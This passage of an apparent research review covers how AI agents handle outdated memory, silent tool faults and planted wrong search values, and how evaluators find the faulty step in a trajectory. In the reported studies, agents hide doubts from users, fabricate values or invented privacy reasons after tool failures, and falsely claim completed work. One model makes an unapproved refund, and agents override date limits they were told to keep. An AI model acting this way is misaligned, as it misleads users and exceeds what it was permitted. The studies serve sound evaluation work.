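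Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a system that stores facts from conversations and retrieves them later. For the false-premise questions, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The old evidence ranked first in 84.5% of all false-premise cases. LightMem rarely marked old facts as outdated when new evidence arrived, so both versions remained in its memory. In one scenario, the model correctly answered that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, then gave advice for Seattle when a question assumed the user still lived there.

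*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) later ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, giving it retrieved excerpts instead of the full history. The model scored 39.5% overall. Unlike in the earlier experiment, it did better on application than on recognition, with 63.5% versus 61.5% for direct changes and 49% versus 29% for propagated ones. False premises were again the hardest, at 21.5% for direct changes and 12.5% for propagated ones. Which of recognition and application is harder therefore depends on the model and on what it reads.

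Sun and He also explain that application failures are hard to catch because a plan can depend on an old fact without stating it. When GPT-5.5 checked draft answers for outdated assumptions, it found the relevant one in 88% of recognition cases and all false-premise cases, but in only 38% of application cases. Sun and He therefore added a check that starts from what has changed in the user's life and tests whether the draft fits. With this check and a rewriting step, the overall score rose to 73.6%.

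### CUPMem

CUPMem tries to settle conflicts when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. It works in three steps:

1. It extracts possible changes from each new session and files them under categories such as location, health or transport.
2. It searches for older facts that the change might affect, including facts in other categories. A language model then decides whether to keep each one, replace it, mark it as stale, or record that the current value is unknown.
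3. When a question comes, it bases the answer only on facts that are still active, and blocks premises that depend on stale ones.

In the cyclist example, the broken leg is filed under health, and the second step should lead the system to the bike commute, which is filed under transport. The "unknown" label is useful when a fact is no longer safe to rely on but nothing has replaced it. An agent could use a similar label for the health check, since the date has passed but nobody has recorded what happened.

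With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It nearly solved recognition and greatly improved resistance to false premises, but reached only 32% and 43% on application. Having the right fact in memory didn't ensure the model used it in a plan.

Part of the problem may be GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMem with a larger Qwen3.5 model on a subset of the scenarios with propagated changes, and it scored 75% on application. The improvement can't be attributed to the model alone, because they also changed the task so that an agent left a team and returned after others had updated the shared information. CUPMem used about 2 million tokens per episode in that test, roughly nine times as many as the less token-intensive methods.

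CUPMem also relies on a fixed list of personal attributes written by its developers. The list includes where someone lives and how they travel to work, but not airline fares or software versions. An agent that applied the same approach to search results would need to know which kinds of change affect which results.

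## Experiments that plant wrong values in tool outputs

An agent that repeats a wrong tool output may have failed to detect a possible problem, or it may have detected one and used the output anyway. Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting a known wrong value in an output, then looking for it in the agent's reasoning and answer. Most of these experiments use silent faults, which are wrong outputs in the expected format with no error message.

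### Planting a wrong answer in search results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions sorted by how quickly their answers change. Each model wrote its own queries and could search repeatedly, and a real search engine returned up to five results each time. Before the model saw the results, another language model rewrote the relevant passages to support a wrong answer the researchers had chosen in advance.

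Every search returned the planted answer, and the software discarded any result in which it still detected the correct answer. Searching again therefore couldn't help. The agent could avoid the error only by relying on what it already knew or by declining to answer.

The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer gives the planted value, counting only runs in which that value reached the agent. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. The table shows the averages for the 14 models, with examples for a question about who is chancellor of Germany.

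| Planted answer | Example | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once correct, or easily confused with the right answer | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Invented name or implausible number | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |

The top row is the closest to a stale output, but it combines outdated answers with answers that are merely easy to confuse with the correct one, so 68.0% isn't a rate for stale results alone. Individual models ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. An unrelated answer is easier to reject because it is often the wrong type of thing, but agents still gave the unrelated answer in about an eighth of runs.

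Following search results is usually the better policy. Six of the models answered about 53% of the questions correctly from memory and 94% when the search results were accurate. Trusting the results is harder to defend for facts that never change, because a search result can't be more up to date than the model's memory. On questions about such facts, agents replaced a correct answer with the planted one 54% of the time. For example, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when answering from memory, but several switched to Albert II after searching.

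Yang and colleagues also ran four larger models once each on 90 of the questions. About half of the runs that received the planted answer repeated it:

| Model | Repeated the planted answer | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39 of 75 (52%) | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 of 54 (59%) | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32 of 65 (49%) | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 44 of 90 (49%) | 34.9% |

The denominators differ because some runs never received the planted answer, for instance when the agent didn't search. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 repeated it least often as a share of all 90 questions, at 36% each. The samples are too small to rank the models.

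### Other tools and tasks

Agents also repeated errors from other tools. When they delegated document summaries to a second agent, they passed on a false claim planted in its report 40.1% of the time. When a program's printed results for arithmetic problems were off by a fixed factor, agents adopted the wrong number 35.5% of the time. They caught conspicuous errors more often, adopting a planted number in 14.7% of runs when it had the wrong sign, compared with 56.3% when the sign was right.

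In one reading test, an agent had to answer a multiple-choice question about a long document from a second agent's report, in which one altered sentence supported a wrong option. Seven models chose that option 94.7% of the time. Without a report, they got 40.3% of the questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little evidence besides the report. The agent in the flight example is in a similar position because it can't know next month's fares from training.

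In arithmetic, six models adopted a wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied it in the question. The gap may not reflect a special trust in tools, because agents in the tool condition were instructed to use the program to solve the problem. In the search test, where the instructions were only that a tool was available, the rates were similar, at 75.4% and 77.4%.

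### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents often made more tool calls when the outputs were wrong, especially in arithmetic, which suggests that they had detected a problem. Their reasoning gives more direct evidence. The larger of two Qwen3 reasoning models gave the planted answer in 670 search runs. Its reasoning questioned a search result in 397 of these runs and mentioned the correct answer in 191, but the model never warned the user. In arithmetic, it adopted the wrong number in 173 runs. Its reasoning questioned the output in 166 of these and mentioned the correct number in 111, but the model warned the user in only 12.

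A model can mention the right answer only to reject it, so these counts don't show how often a model's reasoning favored one answer and its final response gave another. The labels also overstate doubt somewhat. In a check of 394 search traces, the labeling model found about 16% more conflicts than human reviewers did. OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and these summaries may omit doubts. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in 15% of the search runs where it gave the planted answer.

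Across search and arithmetic, agents warned the user in 4.2% of the answers that contained a planted value. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned users in 53% of its search answers that contained a planted value. The other models warned users in 1.5% of such answers across both tasks. Muse still gave the planted answer about as often as the average model, so its warnings gave users a reason to check its answers but didn't make them more accurate.

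### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried adding three instructions to the prompt with six models. One was to compare the search result with the agent's own knowledge and the task's requirements, another was to run a different search if the result conflicted with either, and the last was to report any conflicting claims to the user.

| Addition to the prompt | Accuracy with correct results | Adoption of planted answers |
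|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% |

Because the agents didn't receive the planted answer on the same questions each time, the researchers also compared results on matched questions. Adoption of the planted answer fell by 5.3 points with the instruction to compare, 4.0 with the one to verify and 2.9 with the one to disclose. In search, the drop from the instruction to verify was statistically significant for only two of the six models, and GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rose slightly.

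The researchers recommend the instruction to verify over the instruction to compare, because the instruction to compare reduced accuracy when the search results were correct. But nearly all of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Accuracy for the other five models changed by less than a point. Qwen3-30B also received the planted answer in about half as many runs as before, so it probably took the instruction as a reason to answer without searching. For the other models, the instruction to compare made them adopt the planted answer less often, with little loss of accuracy.

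Labels on the search results helped a little. When the prompt told agents to consider a result's stated reliability, the label "Low" reduced adoption by 4.0 points on matched questions, while "High" made no clear difference. Without that instruction, no label had a significant effect. A label wouldn't help with every mismatched output, because the airline's own system could rightly be labeled "High" when it returns accurate fares for the wrong day.

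Training had mixed effects. Direct preference optimization, which worked well in TicToc, lowered adoption by only 1 to 5 points in three models. This task may be harder to learn than TicToc's, because a TicToc agent can use the length of the pause, whereas a well-written false result may contain no sign that it is false. Training on examples of successful runs increased GPT-OSS-20B's adoption by about 10 to 12 points and reduced its accuracy. Those examples came from a Qwen model, which may have made them a poor fit. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, largely preserved accuracy but reduced adoption in only one of the three models. Training a smaller Gemma model to imitate a teacher's responses cut its accuracy when tool results were correct from 93% to between 59% and 73%.

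The researchers also examined the internal activity of three models after a calculation. Among the outputs that the models accepted, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell correct ones from wrong ones almost perfectly. The classifier might have relied on a simpler difference, such as an implausibly large number, so the result doesn't prove that the models detected the errors.

Steering, which changes this activity directly, could make a model adopt wrong tool outputs less often. A mild change cut Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy when given wrong outputs from 23% to 29%. The strongest change cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy when given correct outputs fell from 100% to 10%. In the other two models, lower adoption brought little or no gain in accuracy.

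### Faults with and without an error message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents notice a fault when it happens. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel booking service and a car's controls. In some runs a tool call failed with an explicit error because it timed out, the tool was missing or one of its parameters had been renamed. In others the call seemed to succeed but returned a wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%, a list with an item missing or a field that had been replaced. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally.

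A judging model read the call, the output and what the agent said next, without knowing whether there had been a fault. Across 1,920 trials, including some without faults, agents treated the output as a problem in:

- 91.3% of trials with an explicit error
- 58.8% of trials with a silent fault
- 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong with the call.

The last figure matters because an agent that complained about every output would catch every fault. Suppose agents report a problem for unrelated reasons in a share *b* of trials, with or without a fault, and notice the fault itself in a share *d*. The share of faulty trials in which they report a problem is then

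*r* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*b*, so *d* = (*r* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

After correcting for unrelated complaints (*b* = 0.268), the estimated share of faults that agents noticed was about 88% for explicit errors but only 44% for silent faults. They therefore missed an estimated 56% of silent faults, compared with 41% before the correction. The calculation assumes that unrelated complaints are equally common with and without faults, which may not be true.

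Kraishan calculated the baseline false-alarm rate only from trials in which the call succeeded. The simulated services sometimes return genuine errors, such as a failed login, and agents acknowledged 90% of those. Counting these acknowledgements as false alarms would have overstated how often agents complain without cause. The resulting 26.8% baseline may still include sensible comments about valid but unwelcome results.

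Reasoning models reported faults 9.3 percentage points less often, on average, than non-reasoning models from the same family. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but no more likely to finish the task in the same state as a fault-free run. The difference in reporting was clearest for Qwen and uncertain for DeepSeek. A model that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it, which may have affected reasoning models more because they can consider a problem before they say anything.

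An agent can discard a suspicious value without saying so and give a better answer, which lowers the adoption rate without raising the detection rate. This could also explain the advantage Yang and colleagues found for reasoning in their search test, where adoption was 18 to 19 points lower for the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models than for the standard versions.

Silent faults had little effect on whether agents finished in the expected state. Agents did so in 60.4% of trials with these faults, versus 63.3% when two fault-free runs were compared with each other. But this measure covers only changes to the simulated service. Quoting the wrong fare doesn't change the airline's database, so an agent could mislead the traveler and still pass.

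### When searching is worse than not searching

A fall in accuracy after a planted error shows that the error did harm, but not whether the agent would have done better without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) added that comparison with a no-feedback condition, in which the agent could still search but received no information about the question. The prompt and the available actions stayed the same across conditions, and only the search results changed.

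The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on 300 questions that require facts from several pages. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| What the searches returned | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Accurate pages | 44.8 |
| A misleading page first, then accurate pages | 39.1 |
| No information | 22.3 |
| Related pages that didn't support the answer | 9.5 |
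| Paragraphs from the wrong pages | 4.7 |

Scores fell below the no-information baseline when searches kept returning misleading pages, but mostly recovered when later pages were accurate. GPT-4o's score dropped similarly, from 52.7 with no information to 2.8 with paragraphs from the wrong pages. But it used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps when given the wrong paragraphs, so it may often have run out of steps without believing what it read. The models are also old, and a newer one might abandon a fruitless search sooner.

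Qwen2.5-7B's early expressions of uncertainty were associated with failure rather than recovery. Warning the models that tools might be unreliable raised their scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an automatic check that ran each query twice and rejected the results if they differed too much. With Qwen2.5-7B, the check rejected every corrupted page but raised the model's score by at most 5.9 points. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.7 to 4.8 points. Rejecting a bad result leaves the agent with only its own knowledge, which may not be enough. The check would also miss the error in the flight example, because two searches for 4 March would return the same fares.

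In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models a search tool for difficult research questions, but deleted every document that supported the correct answer and left only irrelevant or misleadingly similar ones. In four attempts at each question, the models found the answer at least once for 6.2% of questions on average, compared with 26.1% without tools. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and 8.0% with the search tool.

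The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* concludes that searching leads agents to abandon correct hunches when they find no confirmation. This is plausible, but the conditions with and without search also had different instructions. The prompt without tools told models to commit to their best guess, while the standard search prompt told them to cross-check sources and acknowledge uncertainty. Some of the correct answers missing from the search condition may therefore have been guesses that the agents withheld. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their no-feedback condition by keeping the prompt the same.

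Even when the supporting documents were available, the models used them in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. This is well below the 68% adoption rate for planted answers, but the tasks differ. A rewritten FreshQA result directly answers the question, whereas a supporting document for a research question may hold only one of many clues. Fan and colleagues also found that more than half of the agents' queries were not based on anything they had retrieved. Such an agent might make little use of a helpful clue but still repeat a ready-made answer.

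### Outputs with no usable value

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent tells the user when a tool returns nothing usable, in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked for private facts that the model couldn't know from training, such as the balance of a fictional account. The model had to call a tool, and every call failed. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or invented a reason for not giving one, such as a privacy policy.

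The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, with an instruction in the prompt to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The model was dishonest in 97 of 688 responses (14.1%), but never when the tool reported an error. The rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. It was 18.6% when the result was outdated or expired, compared with 7.0% under a neutral prompt without that instruction. Each of the last three rates comes from 86 responses.

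The best remedy was to make the model write a status line before its answer, marking the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED". This reduced dishonest responses from 97 to 6, while a plain instruction to verify the output reduced them only to 45. Sethi and colleagues argue that the status line works because it gives the model an alternative to answering. It also helped with prompts from three widely used agent frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate of dishonest responses fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

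Every output in the test was unusable, so the result doesn't show how often the status line would lead an agent to reject a usable one. The status line's description of failure lists errors, empty results and unreadable text, but not results for the wrong date. A complete list of fares for 4 March might therefore get an "OK" even if the search was for another date.

### Why an instruction to check seemed to work in only one study

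Yang and colleagues got agents to adopt planted wrong values less often by telling them to verify conflicting results. Kraishan added a similar line to the prompts of two Claude Haiku 4.5 models, but it didn't raise detection. For silent faults, detection went from 60.6% to 59.6%. These findings may be compatible for several reasons.

Kraishan told agents "after every tool call, briefly check whether the result is what you expected", but didn't say what to do if it wasn't. The verification prompt applied only when a result conflicted with the agent's knowledge or the task, and it required a different search. Like Kraishan's instruction, TicToc's short reminder to consider elapsed time didn't specify an action and had little or no effect.

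The agents also had different information to check tool outputs against. A model may already know the answer to a FreshQA question, but it can learn the fuel level in a simulated car only from earlier steps. Kraishan notes that in *Tools Fail*, a 2024 study by Sun, Min and colleagues, a short disclaimer did improve detection of silent errors. The models in that study were asked to judge a single output, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice a fault while carrying out a longer plan.

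The studies also measured different outcomes. Kraishan counted statements that something was wrong, while the search study counted wrong answers. An instruction could lead an agent to discard a bad value without mentioning it, which would reduce wrong answers without increasing Kraishan's count.

Finally, the effects may not differ much. Verification reduced adoption in search by 4 points on average. Kraishan had about 94 silent-fault trials with the extra line and as many without it, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 14 points, and the test could not rule out an improvement of 4 points.

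The verification prompt probably helped by reminding the model to consult its own knowledge. In the search test, a follow-up query couldn't find the correct answer because the software planted the wrong one in those results too. Reliance on the model's own knowledge would also explain why the prompt reduced adoption of the wrong answer by 6 to 7 points for facts that change slowly or never, but by less than 3 for facts that change quickly. In the summary task, the prompt made no difference for research papers published after the models' training. An agent looking up a fare would have little knowledge to consult, so it would need the new search to return better information.

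### How well planted values represent an agent's own mistakes

A planted value is most like an outdated copy of a web page, such as the Slack page that Claude may have kept rereading. The adoption rates are probably a better guide to that case than to the wrong date in the flight example.

The flight agent can find its error by comparing two dates, without knowing anything about fares. In the FreshQA test, the query may be good and the result explicitly supports a false answer, so the agent needs its own knowledge of the subject to catch the error. That should make planted errors harder to detect than mismatched dates. But an agent that misread the date may misread it again when checking its work, whereas a planted error doesn't depend on the agent misunderstanding anything.

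The chance of recovery also differs. A corrected search would immediately fix the flight agent's mistake, but no search could fix a planted FreshQA answer. Kraishan's design is closer to the flight case in this respect because each fault occurred only once. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) compares single and repeated faults in data analysis. In one example, the tool returns a plausible amount for the wrong store, while the original table still has the correct amount. A second attempt often helped when the fault occurred once, but when the fault was repeated, agents kept adopting wrong answers even after checking.

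Some experiments used genuine text about the wrong subject instead of false statements. Like fares for another day, the related pages in Zhang and colleagues' test and the remaining documents in Fan and colleagues' test may be accurate but don't answer the question. But those studies measured correct answers, so they can't show how often an agent presented the irrelevant material as the answer.

The adoption rates don't measure how often users receive such errors. That frequency is the share of conversations in which the agent gets a mismatched search result (*m*) multiplied by the share of those in which it answers from that result (*a*). For example, if *m* is 2% and *a* is 68%, users receive the error in about 1.4% of conversations. An experiment that plants a fault in every run can estimate *a* for that kind of fault, but not *m*.

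A closer test would put the error in the agent's search call instead of the tool's output. Researchers could ask an agent to finish answering a question about fares on 14 March, and give it a record in which it had already searched for 4 March and received accurate fares for that day. A new search for 14 March would return the right fares. The test would measure how often agents notice the wrong date, how often they search again, and how often they present the 4 March fares as the answer.

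## How evaluators find the step that went wrong

Evaluators can grade an agent's final answer, the format of its tool calls, the records it leaves in a database, or its whole trajectory. These methods can give different results for the same run. Only the trajectory shows where an error occurred, and even experts who read it often name different steps.

### What each kind of grading catches and misses

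| Evidence | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A fare that differs from the true one | A mismatched search that happens to give the right fare |
| Format of each call | A missing argument or an impossible date | A well-formed search for the wrong day |
| End state of a database | A ticket for the wrong day, or a change nobody requested | A false statement that changes no records |
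| Whole trajectory | A wrong argument, or a claim that no output supports | A value that changed after the search, unless the evaluator also has the new value |

Someone who grades only answers can miss many mismatched searches, because a search under the wrong condition can still give the right answer. If the answer differs between the condition asked about and the one searched with probability *q*, the agent is still right with probability 1 − *q*. Suppose a museum's hours differ between two Tuesdays 1% of the time. An agent that always looked up the wrong Tuesday would score 99%, and the error would show only when the hours differed, such as on a public holiday.

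A format check takes little compute and can run before the call, without the right answer being known. But it can't catch a wrong date that is correctly formatted, such as 4 March instead of 14 March.

### ThinkingBox: grading the records an agent leaves

Microsoft's ThinkingBox grades agents mainly by what they change. In *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveler asks a support agent to add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The agent checks the reservation and says it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty. Someone who graded only the reply might pass the run, and the traveler would discover the failure at check-in.

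*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the full benchmark of 507 tasks, which cover retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each run starts from the same records in an isolated copy of the system, and a simulated user gives details only when the agent asks. A program then compares the final database with the expected one and fails the run if any change is wrong, missing or extra. In 30 tasks, the evaluators also check the agent's reply, for example to see whether it includes a warning that the hotel can't guarantee the room preference.

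The program doesn't check the order of the calls. An agent might read the support ticket first, skip an unnecessary lookup or retry after an error, and still finish the job. A test that required a fixed order would reject those runs.

The researchers ran each model 20 times on every task. Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed. Many of the failed runs would have passed a weaker test:

- 84.9% ended with a reply that signaled completion and asked no question.
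- 80.9% also included at least one call that changes records.
- 67.2% also had no explicit error in the last tool response.

The last figure may include runs in which an earlier call failed. A better guide is the category of failures in which the agent successfully changed a record and left no tool error or failed lookup unresolved, but still produced the wrong result. On average, this category made up 10.3% of a model's failures. Successful but wrong changes are probably more common than that, because each run got only one label and labels for unresolved tool problems took priority.

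In an example from Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveler asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveler it was done. The booking system accepted the change, so a format check would have found nothing wrong.

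End-state grading is much less useful when an agent only answers a question, because quoting the wrong fare changes no records. It would catch the mistake, though, if the flight agent bought a ticket for 4 March.

The verdict also doesn't show how serious a failure is. After further training, Qwen3.8-27B left the hotel booking alone in all 20 attempts, but in one of them the final records didn't match the expected ones because a tag was missing. The all-or-nothing rule treats that missing tag the same as an unauthorized refund.

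### WebJudge: grading from screenshots

Evaluators usually can't inspect the database behind a live website. For their tests on Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues therefore built WebJudge, which uses language models to decide from screenshots whether an agent completed its task:

1. A model lists the task's key requirements, such as a location and a minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that reach a set threshold.
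3. It reads the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

The selection matters because Operator, one of the agents tested, often produced more than 100 screenshots. Giving a judge all of them can exceed its context limit, but if it gets only the last one, it can miss a filter that the agent set earlier.

WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final response. Xue and colleagues found that false claims in these responses often led another judge to pass failed runs. WebJudge can catch a wrong date on a search form even if the agent describes the results as correct, but it could pass an agent that finds the right fare and then misquotes it.

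With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judging model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. A version that used a small, specially trained model to select screenshots reached 87.0%. Three earlier judges scored between 67% and 80%. The six agents failed about 61% of their tasks, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored about 61%.

A judge can estimate the overall success rate well and still misjudge many runs. People passed 61.3% of Operator's 300 runs and WebJudge passed 58.3%, but they agreed on only 83.7% of the runs. These figures imply that WebJudge passed about 20 failed runs and failed about 29 successful ones. Those mistakes matter more for finding out why a particular run failed than for estimating the success rate.

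Fixed rules that are too strict can be less accurate than a model judge. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, people judged that an agent using Claude 3.7 succeeded 55.1% of the time. The benchmark's own rules gave 30.8%, while WebJudge, a model judge, gave 52.6% when using GPT-4o.

### Labeling the 14 March trajectory

A verdict of "failure" doesn't show which step went wrong. The table labels the version of the flight example in which the agent notices that the date is wrong but uses the fares anyway.

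| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 14 March. | None |
| 2 | The agent searches for 4 March. | First wrong argument |
| 3 | The tool returns three fares, the lowest €96, without a date. | First chance to notice |
| 4 | The agent reasons that the search was for 4 March but that the fares will do. | Decision not to re-query |
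| 5 | The agent answers that the cheapest flight on 14 March costs €96. | Unsupported claim |
| 5 | The answer doesn't say that the search was for 4 March. | Missing disclosure |

If the agent never noticed the date, step 4 would contain no reasoning about it. The evaluator could record that the agent missed a chance to search again, but would have no evidence that it decided not to.

One of the two labels at step 5 can also apply without the other. An agent might write, "The cheapest flight on 14 March costs €96, according to fares for 4 March." The claim would still lack support, but the user could see that the fares were for a different date.

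If the user had changed the date after the search, or if the fare had gone stale, the agent's first error would be not searching again.

### Checking the arguments, the values and the cause

An evaluator can find the first wrong argument by listing the conditions in the request and comparing them with the arguments of each call. Here the cities match but the date doesn't. The list has to reflect the request as it stood at the time of the call. Otherwise, a search for 4 March would look wrong in the conversation where the user later changed the date. This check misses any condition that the tool has no argument for.

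Next, the evaluator traces each value in the answer to the call that returned it. The €96 fare appears only in the output of a search for 4 March, so it doesn't support a claim about the 14th. If the agent had quoted €105, the evaluator would find no source. This check would also have caught Claude's false report that a tool had returned 491, because the recorded output was 492. If an agent has calculated a value, such as the difference between two fares, the evaluator has to trace the inputs and repeat the calculation.

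These checks find errors, but neither shows that an error caused the failure. To test this, the evaluator can rerun the agent from the suspect step with the argument corrected. In the example, the rerun succeeds if the agent recommends the €134 evening flight.

One successful rerun is weak evidence because agents vary from run to run. Li and colleagues found that Kimi-K3, an open model, passed 68 of the 507 tasks every time and failed 31 every time. On the other 408, identical attempts sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

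The evaluator therefore needs a comparison group. One group of reruns would continue from the search with the wrong date, 4 March, and another from the corrected search. Suppose 8 of 20 agents succeed in the first group because they notice the date and search again, and 19 of 20 succeed in the second. The wrong date then lowers the success rate from 95% to 40%, and 40% is also the rate at which agents recover from the error.

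### Reruns when the web keeps changing

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a rerun may also differ because the world has changed. If the evaluator repeats the flight search a week later, the fares may be different. The rerun can still show whether the agent uses the right list, but not which fare was cheapest when the user asked. Replaying saved outputs would keep the earlier steps the same, but the original run has no saved output for the corrected search.

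Search tools restricted by date partly solve the problem. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) define a tool *T*ₜ that returns only information dated up to *t*. A version with both a start and an end date covers a set period, such as a single year. Evaluators can keep the date limit fixed across reruns, or change it to see how an answer depends on newer information.

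The researchers used such tools to test whether agents could fill in missing words in the abstracts of papers on scientific breakthroughs. The agents could search Google, but only for results dated before a cutoff, which was set three years before the paper's publication, at publication, or three years after. For papers from 2003, GPT-4o's text scored 0.91, 0.93 and 0.94 with these cutoffs for similarity to the original, where 1 is identical in meaning. The cutoff made little difference, perhaps because GPT-4o had seen many of the papers in training, which a limit on search results doesn't affect.

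It also can't fully restore the web as it was on an earlier day. A live search engine searches the pages it has now, so it may return a page with an old date whose text has since changed, and it may rank the results differently than it did then.

The agents also tended to reset the date limit, a problem much like the wrong date in the flight example. Xian and colleagues told them not to. An evaluator could prevent this by setting the limit in software the agent can't control.

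Simulated websites give evaluators more control. Microsoft's SentinelBench has ten, including a calendar and a stock-trading site. Events on these sites follow a script, whatever the agent does. Evaluators can therefore repeat a run with the same price change at the same moment, which they can't do with a real airline's website.

### Benchmarks for finding the decisive error

Reading every trajectory by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Who&When benchmark, built from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

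The annotators used the logs to judge which step was the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. Formally, let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a trajectory *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ be the trajectory that follows from correcting step *t*. In a failed run, the decisive error is the smallest *t* for which *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual scores. Step accuracy is how often a method names the exact step that went wrong. Agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step. The flight example has only one agent, so any guess would score 100% on agent accuracy.

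In the original study, the best results were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. Random guessing would find the step about 10% of the time in a ten-step run, typical of the benchmark's automatically assembled teams, and about 3% of the time in a run of about 33 steps, typical of its hand-built system. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a later method found the correct step in only 36.2% of runs.

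Newer methods give the judge more structure than a raw log:

- *FALAT* (2026) and *DeFA* (2026) trace which earlier steps each step depends on. *FALAT* outperformed two specialized methods on Who&When. In *DeFA*, removing the links that show how an error spreads lowered step accuracy.
- AgentRx, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes, has a model write rules that a correct run should follow. It checks each step against them and gives the results to a judge. For the flight example, one rule might be that every search must use 14 March.
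- *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives each step a reward score and names the step with the lowest one.

These methods start from runs that someone has already marked as failures, so they would miss the flight agent that searched for the wrong day and got the right fare by luck. By the definition above, that run has no decisive error because there is no failure to reverse. To find such runs, an evaluator also has to check the search arguments in successful trajectories.

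Benchmark labels can also attribute a failure to an agent when the surrounding software was at fault. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned all the Who&When logs and found that 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-built system ended when the model provider's content filter caused a crash. In 25 of them, the experiment's software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute 4 of those 25 failures to the coordinating agent and the other 21 to another agent. An agent may have made a serious mistake earlier in some of these runs, but correcting it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the crash.

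### The first error or the last missed chance

In the flight example, the agent could have succeeded by entering the right date at step 2 or by searching again at step 4. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, step 2 is the step that went wrong because it comes first. The definition in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also covers the point at which someone responsible for stopping an error missed the last chance to do so. In this run, that point is the final answer, because the agent could have searched again until then.

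Wang and colleagues describe a run in which it is harder to choose the step that went wrong. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The researchers treat the renaming as the origin of the failure. But if the agent had left its account alone and still written to the wrong person, it might have waited just as long. Checking the recipient at any point in those 81 turns could have ended the wait.

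To see how often these points differ, the researchers had Claude read 88 Who&When runs and find the earliest error that contributed to the failure. Claude chose the same step as the human label in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, the wrong assumption was usually already in the agents' plan or notes, and the human label marked the step that acted on it. When it chose a later step, the agents had usually repaired the labeled error, and something else caused the failure.

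The same study suggests that agents often miss chances to catch their errors. Of 95 failed runs, including 7 from another collection, 68 contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on, like the agent that noticed the wrong date. In 32 runs, the evidence was already available when the error first appeared, just as the user's "14 March" was in the context before the agent searched for the 4th.

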